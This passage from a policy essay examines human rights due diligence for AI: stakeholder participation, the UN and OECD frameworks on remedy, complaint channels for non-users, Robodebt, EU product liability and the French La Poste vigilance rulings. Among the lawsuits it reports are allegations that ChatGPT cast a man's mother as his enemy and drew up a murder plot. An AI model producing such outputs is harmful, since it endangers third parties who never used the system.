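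Larger reviews of participatory projects also find that participants influence some decisions much more than others. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed research articles on 80 projects. All 80 projects let stakeholders shape the user interface. Only eight gave them a say in the model, such as which features it used or what its decision threshold was, and three involved them throughout. An earlier study, *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021), found that the people who ran such projects usually decided who counted as a stakeholder. In some projects, participants could discuss how to deploy the AI but not whether to deploy it.

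Mushkani (2026) reports somewhat more encouraging findings in *Voices in the Loop*. Of 131 projects, 85 involved people in formulating the problem and 72 in governance, but only 16 in training the model and 9 in developing it. Kallina and colleagues found no comparable early involvement in commercial projects. None of their ten interviewees had set a system's objective with users or affected non-users, and eight said that most outside engagement came late.

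The difference probably comes from the choice of projects. Mushkani looked mainly at public, civic and humanitarian work and excluded projects without a documented way for people to influence decisions. Mushkani says the collection isn't a census, and it favours projects with good English-language websites. The collection shows that people can help define a problem, but not that they usually do. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) concludes that most efforts consult people in a single phase or for a short time, while experts keep control of problem definition and deployment.

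There is much less evidence on whether participation prevents harm. *Queering the Audits* (2026) had 16 people look for possible harms to queer communities in four invented cases based on existing AI systems. All 16 came from one conference and had technical backgrounds in AI. The study did not compare their findings with those of an ordinary technical audit of the same systems, so it can't show that they found anything such an audit would have missed. The paper presents the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

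### One consultation for hundreds of systems

For very large companies that develop or use hundreds of AI systems, the OECD accepts that engagement at several stages of each system "might not be feasible". It says these companies may instead engage "at a higher level" and apply the lessons to individual products. Engagement on a specific product may be practical only in certain high-risk contexts.

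Consulting affected people separately about every system is difficult in practice. A company with 300 systems would need 900 meetings to give each one the three that Amsterdam held with its council, and many would be about spam filters and meeting summaries. Some lessons also apply to more than one system. Women who have suffered image abuse can explain once why quick removal matters, and the company can apply that to every product that makes or hosts pictures.

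But general engagement misses details. Amsterdam's council was able to object to the use of year of birth because the team had shown it the variables in one particular algorithm. A meeting on "fairness in our AI systems" is unlikely to have prompted that objection. The OECD doesn't specify how a company should show that it applied a general lesson to a product, so a company could cite a yearly forum whenever it is asked about engagement.

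Reserving specific engagement for high-risk systems is also circular. The OECD suggests that a company could screen new systems with a questionnaire and examine the risky ones more closely. If only staff fill it in, a harm they don't recognise gets a low score, and the company never consults the people who could have corrected that score. One solution is to let a general panel see the full list of systems and request a closer examination of any of them. The company would still avoid hundreds of consultations but would no longer decide alone which systems need one.

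OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that helped to press for strong wording, praises the OECD's guidance for emphasising engagement with affected people at every step. Its main complaint on this subject is that the OECD only implies how little other AI standards and laws do for engagement and remedy. The OECD tells companies that they can meet many of its expectations by following those other frameworks properly, so a company could do that, assume it had covered everything and never speak to anyone outside.

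OECD Watch also criticises the guidance for not drawing attention to governments as users of AI and, in repressive states, as possible misusers of it. In such states, engagement can be dangerous. For example, a dissident whom the police track with a company's software may risk arrest by meeting the company. The UN guide recommends direct engagement only where it won't expose people to further abuse.

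### Unpaid work and a show of consent

Critics of participation often use a ladder of citizen participation that Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, published in 1969. On the lowest rungs, officials only manage dissent. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein called tokenism, they invite comments but keep the power to decide. At the top, citizens hold power. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many AI initiatives on the middle rungs, including user surveys and one-off consultations that give people no enforceable influence.

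Amsterdam's council would also belong there, since the city could ignore its advice. Yet the council changed which variables the algorithm used, so engagement without power isn't always worthless. A company may, however, take credit for consulting people who opposed the project. If survivors asked the image generator's developer to drop the feature, and it then announced that it had "worked with survivors", it would be presenting their attendance as consent.

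Participation also takes people's time, and victims of abuse may have to describe it again to strangers. Tawana Petty, who campaigned for years against police facial recognition in Detroit, said she was "beyond exhausted". In September 2020 she had told the city council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents, but the council extended the contract anyway. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated her objection as one preference to weigh against crime victims' wish for more tools. Their evidence is a radio station's report of the hearing, which may have left out parts of the debate.

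Paying people is the simplest response to the complaint about unpaid work, and the participation ledger would make contributions traceable so that people could claim payment. But payment doesn't give them any influence, and someone who depends on fees from the company may become reluctant to criticise the company. An independent fund could pay them instead.

Unions can offer more independence because they have their own money and members and can withhold cooperation. Pandey and Saxena point to UTOPIA, an early Scandinavian participatory design project, where union power backed a legal agreement on workers' participation. French courts strengthened unions' position by enforcing La Poste's duty to consult them, while the EU has weakened it by cutting back engagement duties. Unions are well placed to speak for warehouse staff under AI surveillance, but they have no obvious mandate to speak for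 welfare applicants or the woman in the photograph.

For people without a union, the OECD accepts independent experts, human rights defenders and civil society groups as alternatives where direct consultation isn't possible. The UN guide adds that affected people may need to choose their own expert to check whether a company's measures work. For instance, women whom strangers have depicted with the generator could choose someone from a support group to inspect its test results, without having to face the company themselves.

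The strongest safeguard against tokenism is to require outside approval before the company can go ahead. Of the cases Pandey and Saxena studied, Oakland, California, comes closest to this. Before the city acquires surveillance technology, its elected council must consider a recommendation from a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four features: a legal power to refuse that exists before any consultation, a body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly review.

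Even there, the elected council holds the veto, and the commission can only advise it. The commission's nine members are volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had failed to give it documents it requested. Detroit passed a similar law in 2021, but the police can bypass prior approval in emergencies they define themselves. A city can bind public bodies like these by ordinance, but binding a private developer would take a law, a contract or at least a board rule that managers can't waive before a launch.

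A veto has drawbacks too. Up to 15 people on Amsterdam's council spoke for about 35,000 welfare recipients, some of whom may have disagreed. Stopping the algorithm also left the old process in place. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, and human caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. An applicant could reasonably have preferred a better algorithm to the existing caseworkers. The woman in the photograph faces no such trade-off, because a tool that undresses her offers her no benefit. The case for a veto is therefore much stronger for people like her than for a welfare panel, which may do more good with the right to see the evidence and receive a reasoned answer.

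## Remedy for people harmed by AI

A person whom an AI system has already harmed needs remedy, because consultation comes too late to help her. Remedy is the sixth step of due diligence, and it is where harm to people and risk to the company differ most visibly.

Suppose the developer of the image generator insures itself against claims over sexual images and agrees to pay the first €50,000 of each claim itself. If the woman in the photograph sues and wins €250,000, the insurer pays €200,000. If she can't afford to sue, nobody pays her anything. The developer has capped its loss either way, and strangers still have the images. Insurance gives her some protection if she wins, because there is money to pay her even if the developer goes bankrupt. A disclaimer helps her less. The terms of service can make the stranger promise not to misuse the product and to cover the developer's legal costs,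 but that only moves the loss from the developer to him.

### What the UN Guiding Principles ask for

Under Principle 22 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy, or cooperate in providing one, through legitimate processes. Under Principle 29, it should also set up or join a complaint mechanism that people at risk of harm can use directly. According to the official commentary, people can use the mechanism without alleging a human rights abuse, so the company can learn of a problem while it is still small. The company should not use the mechanism to stop people from going to court.

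Principle 31 sets eight criteria for judging such a mechanism. Applied to the image generator, they would mean roughly the following.

| Criterion | What the generator's complaint process would need |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | The women in the images have reason to trust it, and someone answers for its fairness |
| Accessible | They know it exists and can use it without an account, a lawyer or good English |
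| Predictable | Published steps, time limits and possible outcomes |
| Equitable | Fair access to advice and information, such as the record of how someone made the image |
| Transparent | News about her own complaint, and public figures on how complaints end |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes that respect her rights, so no payment in return for leaving the images up |
| A source of continuous learning | Engineers use the complaints to improve the filter |
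| Based on engagement and dialogue | The developer designs the process with the people who will need it, and seeks agreement with them |

The commentary also says that a company cannot legitimately decide complaints against itself. If dialogue fails, an independent third party should decide. A report form that only the developer's safety team reads doesn't meet this condition, even if the team works quickly.

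### Five forms of remedy once images have spread

According to the OECD, remedy aims to put people back, where possible, in the situation they would be in if the harm had not happened. The OECD names five forms of remedy, and a company may need to combine several.

| Form | What the woman could receive | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | The developer deletes the images, and platforms take down the posts | Nobody can reach the copies on private phones or make viewers forget |
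| Compensation | Money for distress, lost earnings and legal costs | Someone has to put a price on the harm, and the images remain |
| Rehabilitation | Psychological care, and help with finding and reporting new copies | Copies may reappear after the funding ends |
| Satisfaction | An apology, and a written statement that the images are fake, which she can show to an employer | A public statement may draw more attention to the images |
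| Guarantees of non-repetition | The developer blocks edits of real people's photographs or withdraws the feature | This mostly protects other women |

Restitution depends on speed because copies spread. If the number of copies of an image doubled every 12 hours, there would be 16 to remove after two days and more than 16,000 after a week. Real images spread less evenly, but the developer's own copy soon becomes the least important one. StopNCII.org, a free service for victims of image abuse, turns an image into a digital fingerprint that participating platforms use to find matching uploads, but it doesn't help with copies on other sites.

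According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), North Carolina has extended its law on private images to realistic depictions made with AI, so the person depicted can sue for damages and for a court order to have the image destroyed. Such an order helps only against people they can identify and bring to court.

A company may find it easier to apologise than to offer other forms of remedy. According to the authorities, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the alleged shooter's ChatGPT account over violent content eight months earlier but had not told the police, for which its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. Newsday reports that the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". A lawsuit for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with a catastrophic brain injury, seeks damages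 and an order that would make OpenAI ban users whose accounts it has deactivated for violent misuse. In the UN's terms, the apology is satisfaction, the damages would be compensation, and the order would be a guarantee of non-repetition.

### Remedy in other AI frameworks

For each due diligence step, the OECD lists matching provisions in other frameworks. For remedy, the list includes Article 12 of the EU's corporate due diligence directive, the UN Guiding Principles and some national guidance. It includes nothing from the EU AI Act, the NIST risk framework or ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

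NIST asks organisations to let end users and affected communities report problems and appeal against a system's outcomes. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control that lets outsiders report adverse impacts. These provisions would help a person harmed by AI complain, but they don't entitle that person to a remedy.

The AI Act is harder to classify because it gives people a right to complain to a regulator and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts these rights as redress. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) argues that the Act neither provides individuals with redress mechanisms nor guarantees them compensation. The disagreement is about whether a complaint counts as redress. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a complaint is a way to seek one of the five forms of remedy, so the OECD's omission is defensible.

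The OECD's list is uneven, however, so a missing entry proves little unless it is checked against the underlying text. For the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the OECD cites Article 14, on terms and conditions, but omits Article 54, which lets users seek compensation when a platform breaks its duties under the Act.

### Finding the system and a way to complain

People often need remedy for harm from AI systems they never used. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that the vast majority of the incidents it studied harmed people who had not interacted with the system.

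A person harmed by AI has to notice the harm before seeking a remedy. AI-generated sexual images of a woman can circulate for months in a chat group she doesn't belong to. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software scored him. *Between Niti and Nyaya* identified no instrument in force, among those it studied, that gives a claimant an AI-specific right to learn of the AI's role, challenge it or get an AI-related error corrected.

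She then has to work out which system was responsible. Hopkins and colleagues explain that the output alone may not reveal this, because different inputs can lead to the same output and companies use one system's output as another's input or training data. Watermarks could help, but the researchers call them an open problem. She can identify the system more easily if it posts its images publicly under its own name, as Grok allegedly did with Al-Khatahtbeh's.

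Next she needs a channel that accepts complaints from non-users. xAI, Grok's developer, has a fairly good one. According to its *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), people can report sexual images of themselves without an account, and the company promises to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to tell the person the outcome. The page dates from May 2026, when the US Take It Down Act began requiring platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours, so the law probably explains much of the promise. The process covers content on Grok's own platform, and the page doesn't mention compensation or outside review.

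Google splits complaints about AI-generated content between several forms. One is for people whose likeness another user has generated with the Gemini app, but they can't use it to request removal. If the content is illegal, they have to use a general reporting tool. Google also has a process for removing intimate images, including AI-made ones, from services such as Search, Drive and Photos, and someone else can use it on the victim's behalf. A distressed person could easily pick the wrong form.

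OpenAI takes reports about conversations, shared links and other content through a web form. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, people can report a shared conversation without signing in. The other routes start inside the product, for example with a thumbs-down under a message, so they don't help someone who has never seen the conversation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* gives an email address for reporting harmful outputs, which a non-user could write to. For safety issues, Anthropic asks for enough detail for its staff to replicate the problem. The target of someone else's conversation usually can't supply that, unlike a researcher who has found a flaw.

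There is little public evidence on how companies answer these reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's European form in September 2025 with the account of an invented 13-year-old girl. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, CCDH says researchers reported 20 harmful answers about self-harm and eating disorders. Within two weeks they received one reply, which did not identify the report it concerned. The test was small and is now more than a year old, and the reporter was a user, so it can't show how OpenAI treats third parties today.

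Social media companies also tend to treat appeals as something for users. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only Reddit and X described appeals when discussing how they moderate AI-generated content, and neither explained how it handles appeals about such content specifically. These appeals are for users whose posts a platform has moderated, so they may help a man who posted a fake image but not the woman shown in it.

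### A non-user's complaint to OpenAI

*Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint that Edelson PC filed in San Francisco in April, describes alleged harm to a non-user in unusual detail. The plaintiff, who uses the name Jane Doe, says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her and sent such material to her family, friends and managers. One report gave him an integrity score of 96 per cent and her 26 per cent. No court has yet tested these allegations at trial.

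According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025, and the company closed it. He appealed and lost the same day. The next day OpenAI restored his access and apologised for the inconvenience. Doe wrote to the company on 13 November, named him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. A support employee replied the following day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more. The man later sent her threats, and police arrested him in January 2026.

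If this is accurate, the paying subscriber got a decision, a review and an apology within two days, while his target got one email. But OpenAI said it suspended the subscriber's account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the November emails quoted in the complaint.

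Doe also lacked evidence, because she couldn't see the man's conversations. She knew about his ban and appeal only because he had secretly copied her into his emails to OpenAI. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account blocked until 6 May and to give her lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. Developers have a good reason not to hand over logs to anyone who asks, since a stalker could request his victim's. A judge can weigh the user's privacy against the other person's safety, but Doe had to file a lawsuit to bring the question before one.

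The order also covers only part of what she needs. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish halting a harm (recourse) from correcting it (repair) and compensating for it (reparation). Blocking the account stops this man from using it, but her managers have already read the reports.

### Lawsuits over violence by chatbot users

Third parties who sue a developer must usually also show that its system helped cause their injury, even though another person attacked or threatened them. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court that December. The suit alleges that ChatGPT portrayed Adams to her son as an enemy. It also alleges that OpenAI declined to give the estate the full chat history (Fortune, 2025).

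The case has not reached a verdict. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's order groups such suits as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the Adams suit has joined about a dozen others there.

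Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court. On 13 April 2026 the judge refused to halt that case in favour of the state proceedings, finding "substantial doubt" that they would resolve every issue. According to Daily Journal (2026), the state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Adams, Soelberg's mother, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide. He may therefore be an affected person in the federal case and the immediate wrongdoer in the state case.

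Far more plaintiffs have sued over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*, Bond (2026) reports that 30 people who were present filed complaints in September 2026, after the families of seven other victims had sued in April. The newer complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and wanted to alert the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies this and says public relations played no part. If the plaintiffs prove their allegation, they will have documented a single decision in which a company treated a danger to people as a public relations problem.

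OpenAI's defence in another case shows what such plaintiffs have to overcome. A widow is suing the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI also relies on free speech, but the widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

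The argument that OpenAI could not have known is weaker where its own systems had flagged the user, as they allegedly did in the Doe and Tumbler Ridge cases. Even then, the Tumbler Ridge families may have to show that a warning in June 2025 would have led the police to prevent a shooting eight months later. The woman in the photograph would find causation easier to prove once she had traced the generator, because it made the image that harmed her.

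Courts will have many of these cases to decide. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new suits against the company on 13 and 14 October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, filed four others for private individuals and expects them to join the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. A suit filed in November concerns a plan that ChatGPT allegedly drew up for a North Carolina woman to murder her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

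### Robodebt: ten years of repayment

Australia's Robodebt scheme has come much closer to a final settlement than the chatbot cases. It used simple automation rather than machine learning, but the people it harmed faced the same problems of evidence and complaint. From 2015, the welfare agency compared benefit payments with yearly incomes from tax records, which it averaged over the year's 26 fortnights. If a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no income, the agency assumed she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits, and so calculated that she owed a debt. She then had to disprove it, often with payslips several years old.

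In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

People could appeal from the start, and some won. In 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal began to rule that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings in court, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the scheme continued for everyone else. An appeal process can therefore work for individuals and still fail the UN criterion of continuous learning. The government did not concede in court that a debt based on averaged income alone was unlawful until November 2019, in a test case brought by Deanna Amato.

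The government announced refunds in May 2020. A class action settlement, which Murphy approved in June 2021, added A$112 million, including legal costs. That was about 15 per cent of the money collected, so it did little more than cover interest, and the government did not admit liability. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. The claimants' lawyers then used evidence from the inquiry to challenge the settlement. In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, or about A$1,100 each if shared equally among 433,000 people.

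*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that algorithmic harm is usually small for each person but large in total, and that this is the kind of harm that individual grievance procedures handle worst. Robodebt supports the second point, since the class action achieved what separate appeals had not. But some of the harm was not small, and no payment can repair it. The royal commission heard evidence about people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

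The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, decided against recommending a general compensation scheme. She thought no single set of criteria could fit such varied harm, and that raising welfare benefits would be a better use of the money. Higher benefits might well do more good per dollar, but they would go to current claimants, many of whom Robodebt never affected, and would miss the victims who no longer claim benefits. Under due diligence, whoever caused the harm owes remedy to the particular people who suffered it, so raising benefits is not a substitute for compensating them.

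### EU liability rules from December 2026

Robodebt's victims mostly lost money, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it requires an injured person to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

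Several of its rules would help third parties. An injured person can claim even if she never bought or used the product, and the manufacturer cannot limit its liability to her through a contract. Its liability also does not shrink if someone else's act contributed to the damage. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. These rules address the problems that Doe and the Adams estate had when they tried to get chat logs.

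The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A breach of privacy or an act of discrimination does not count by itself. The woman in the photograph could therefore claim for diagnosed depression caused by the images, but not for humiliation alone. She would also have to show that the product was defective. Courts must consider a product's foreseeable use, but the preamble extends this only to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. That fits a careless user better than a stranger who sets out to degrade someone, but a court could decide either way.

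The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault, which in many countries can cover discrimination or loss of privacy. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

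A job applicant unfairly rejected by an AI system must therefore rely on national liability rules, discrimination law and the EU's data protection regulation, which allows compensation for unlawful use of personal data. The withdrawn directive would have helped the woman less than the job applicant, because image generators are not normally high-risk systems under the AI Act. For systems that are not high-risk, the directive would have let courts presume the causal link only where they considered it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

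## How French courts test a company's risk map

Liability rules help people after they have suffered harm, but France's duty-of-vigilance law also lets people sue a large company earlier, over how it looks for harm and plans to prevent it. French judges have therefore had to decide what a company's list of risks to people must contain.

### The law of 27 March 2017

The law is a response to the collapse of Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people on 24 April 2013. An official report on Vie publique, a French government website, calls the disaster the trigger for a worldwide reaction. Socialist members of the National Assembly introduced a bill in February 2015. The Senate rejected it twice, but the Assembly has the final say and passed it in February 2017.

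The French Parliament's *Loi no 2017-399 du 27 mars 2017 relative au devoir de vigilance* (2017) applies to companies that employ at least 5,000 people in France, or 10,000 worldwide, at the end of two consecutive financial years. Staff of subsidiaries count towards both figures. Each company must publish a vigilance plan and carry it out effectively. The plan has to address serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment from the company's own work, from companies it controls, and from subcontractors and suppliers with whom it has an established relationship. It has five parts:

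1. A risk map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks.
2. Procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers in the light of the map.
3. Suitable action to reduce risks or prevent serious harm.
4. An alert mechanism for reporting risks, which the company must draw up in consultation with its representative trade unions.
5. A system for monitoring these measures and judging how well they work.

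If a company falls short, someone can send it a formal notice asking it to comply. If it hasn't complied within three months, anyone with a sufficient interest can ask a court to order it to do so, and the court can add a penalty for each day of delay. Since a December 2021 reform, only the Paris court of first instance hears these cases.

Parliament had also wanted to let courts impose a civil fine. The Sénat's *Devoir de vigilance des sociétés mères* describes a maximum of €10 million in the original bill, and Le Club des juristes (2017), a legal think tank, gives a range of €10 million to €30 million for the final version. The Constitutional Council, which checks laws against the French constitution, struck out the fine on 23 March 2017 because its terms were too general. According to an English summary from the French Foreign Ministry, the Council left the companies' duties in place.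 Enforcement therefore depends on unions, campaign groups and affected people who are willing to sue.

### Sud-PTT's complaint against La Poste

La Poste, the state-owned postal group, has almost 250,000 staff. The union Sud-PTT objected to how some of its parcel subsidiaries used subcontractors, several of which had allegedly employed undocumented workers. The union pointed to strikes by such workers in 2019 and 2021 at depots of two of these subsidiaries, Chronopost and DPD. It also cited the death of an undeclared worker at another subcontractor after an accident in December 2012. La Poste replied that these cases came from fraud by people without work permits or from a contractor's negligence. It said it had ended its contract with that contractor and that several courts had cleared its subsidiaries.

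Sud-PTT sent La Poste formal notices in July 2020, December 2020 and May 2021, and sued in December 2021. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Jugement rendu le 05 Décembre 2023* (2023) was the first ruling on the substance of a claim under the law. The judges examined La Poste's latest plan, for 2021, and ordered the company to improve four of its five parts. La Poste appealed, but the Cour d'appel de Paris's *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (2025), case RG 24/05193, confirmed all four orders.

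### La Poste's own losses in the risk map

La Poste had built its risk map into its existing risk management, which the UN Guiding Principles allow if the process goes beyond risks to the company. It wrote in its plan that it had assessed its exposure to "the risk of non-compliance" with the duty of vigilance, which is a risk to the company. It then combined the likelihood of each risk with its severity, and judged severity by damage to operations, finances, legal position, people and image. Only one of these five criteria is clearly about harm to people.

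For suppliers in France, La Poste relied mainly on AFNOR's map of 118 business sectors. AFNOR, the French standards body, had rated how serious the consequences would be for a company's finances, legal position, organisation and reputation. On such a scale, an injury to an undocumented driver who is afraid to complain could easily count as minor.

The tribunal quoted these passages without criticising them, and the appeal court didn't discuss the choice of scale. Sud-PTT doesn't seem to have raised the point. A future claimant could, because the appeal court called severity the decisive criterion for a risk map and cited Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles, which concerns severity for people. La Poste's plan is one example and doesn't show how many French companies score severity this way.

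### Four faults in the plan

The courts objected mainly that La Poste's risk map was too general. For example, it listed gender, age, health, disability, sexual orientation and other grounds of discrimination, but did not explain where in the business discrimination was likely or why. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris said a company should look at the specific factors that could lead to harm, such as the type of work, its location, the form of the contract and the resources of the subcontractor. La Poste had also rated whole categories, such as human rights in France, so nobody could tell which human rights risk was the worst.

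La Poste argued that broad categories cover every form a risk can take, and that a list of risk factors would reveal confidential information. The Cour d'appel de Paris answered that the published map need not include every risk and can be brief, but must precisely identify the most serious ones. An AI developer's map would be similarly imprecise if it listed only "misuse of generated content". A more useful entry would specify that users alter photographs to undress women who don't use the product, and can do so directly under a woman's public posts.

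La Poste had complained that ranking risks by severity alone would distort the results. The appeal judges kept severity as the decisive criterion but told companies to look for the areas where harm is both most likely and most serious. This is close to the UN position that severity is the predominant factor.

The second fault was that La Poste did not base its supplier checks on the map. Suppliers filled in a questionnaire, an AFNOR assessor examined the documents of those with poor scores or in priority sectors, and some then received a site visit. The tribunal thought these tools could work well, but it couldn't tell whether La Poste was using them on the worst risks. For instance, La Poste checked subcontracted drivers' licences and alcohol levels, although its map contained no road safety risk. The map included forced labour and child labour, but not illegal employment, which was at the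 centre of the union's complaint. The questionnaire for firms with fewer than ten workers had no question about foreign workers' permits, though La Poste said it would add one.

La Poste had also failed to show that it had consulted the unions properly on its alert mechanism. It had adapted an older whistleblowing system and presented it at yearly meetings, with two slides on the subject in July 2019. Sud-PTT had expressly asked for consultation in its first formal notice, but the slides for the next meeting, in February 2021, contained only diagrams of channels already open. La Poste had no minutes of the discussions. For the appeal court, consultation on this mechanism means exchanging information, views and proposals before the company designs it, and the company must prove that this happened.

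Under French law, companies are meant to draw up the plan with their stakeholders, but the appeal court held that this doesn't oblige them to consult anyone when they make the risk map. A company could therefore satisfy the court without speaking to anyone at risk, if its map were precise enough. French law is weaker here than the OECD's guidance, under which affected people should help to identify the harms.

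The last fault was in the monitoring. La Poste published figures on women in management, sick leave, energy use, electric vehicles and the number of supplier audits, along with good scores from rating agencies. The appeal court found that these figures did not show whether the measures in the plan had been carried out or had prevented serious harm. An AI developer could make the same mistake by publishing how many accounts it had closed for abuse. That number can rise because moderators are working harder or because there is more abuse, and it doesn't measure how many images still get through.

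### Ranking risks before countermeasures count

La Poste first assessed gross risk, then subtracted the effect of its countermeasures to get what it called net risk. It published only the net results, nearly all of which were "minor", "limited" or "under control". The risk to health and safety in France had dropped from moderate to minor within a year, which La Poste attributed to its own measures.

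The tribunal objected that this method rated every risk at a similar low level, so no priorities stood out. La Poste had also assumed that its countermeasures worked when it ranked the risks, although the law requires a company to rank its risks first and then choose measures that suit them. The Cour d'appel de Paris agreed and held that a company must identify, analyse and rank its most serious risks "separately and independently of the measures implemented" (translation by the law firm Gide).

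This matters for AI because developers' safeguards can fail or change quickly. Suppose users ask an image generator to undress real people 100,000 times a month. If the developer believes its filter stops 99 per cent of these requests, it will report a net risk of 1,000 images. If the filter really stops 90 per cent, the generator will produce 10,000. An error of nine percentage points makes the net figure ten times too low, while the gross figure of 100,000 is still correct. Someone who sees only the net figure can't tell how much it depends on the filter.

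A low net score can also lead a company to weaken the safeguard that produced it. In the invented risk register at the start, a prompt filter lowered the score for sexual images from 12 to 6. A manager who sees only the 6 might cut the filter's budget because the problem looks small. If the register also showed the 12, the manager would know how high the risk would be without the filter.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI likewise assesses a model's capabilities before assessing its safeguards, but only for a few catastrophic dangers. French judges expect companies to assess risks separately from safeguards for all serious harm to people that a vigilance plan covers.

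Gross risk is harder to define for an AI model than for a parcel depot. Testers can switch off a filter, but a model trained to refuse certain requests may have no usable version without those refusals. A developer could treat the refusals as part of the product and count only filters, account bans and monitoring as countermeasures. Another might count refusals as a countermeasure too, which would make its gross risk look higher even if its model were no more dangerous, so both developers would need to explain their choice.

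Net risk is still worth publishing because it is the risk people actually face. Without it, a developer with excellent safeguards would look no better than one with none. The appeal court didn't forbid companies from reporting it. A plan can rank gross risks in the map and report the effect of safeguards in the parts on action and monitoring.

### What Sud-PTT did not get

The union Sud-PTT had asked for a list of La Poste's subcontractors and suppliers by subsidiary, service and region. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris refused because the list could run to thousands of companies and change over time, suppliers' names can be trade secrets, and the union had not shown why the public needed them to judge the plan. The tribunal noted that La Poste could instead describe its suppliers by sector, location and size. Such a description is reasonable for readers who want to understand the risks,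 but without names it is harder for outsiders to check whether the company has considered a particular subcontractor.

La Poste also doesn't have to publish its detailed map. The tribunal allowed companies to keep a confidential version with figures for each operational unit, as long as the public version identifies the risks precisely. For an AI developer, this could mean disclosing that people use its image editor to undress strangers, while keeping secret the prompts that defeat its filter. That seems sensible, since publishing the prompts would help abusers more than victims.

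Sud-PTT wanted a penalty of €50,000 for each day La Poste failed to comply. The tribunal saw no need for one, because La Poste had improved its plan every year.

Most importantly for the workers, the tribunal refused to order specific measures against illegal subcontracting, harassment or stress. Sud-PTT wanted La Poste to end its contract with any subcontractor that employed people illegally. The judges mentioned a press report that some undocumented workers had stayed on at a site after La Poste's group dropped their first employer. Ending a contract may therefore do less good than fining the subcontractor and giving it time to comply. The tribunal considered that the company and its stakeholders, not a judge, have to make that choice.

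Sud-PTT did not challenge these refusals on appeal, so the appeal court never ruled on them. The court confirmed everything the parties had put before it, but La Poste described the ruling as a "partial confirmation" with no effect on the company, because it had already carried out some of the orders and had not contested all of them.

### Sixteen suits, four judgments on the merits

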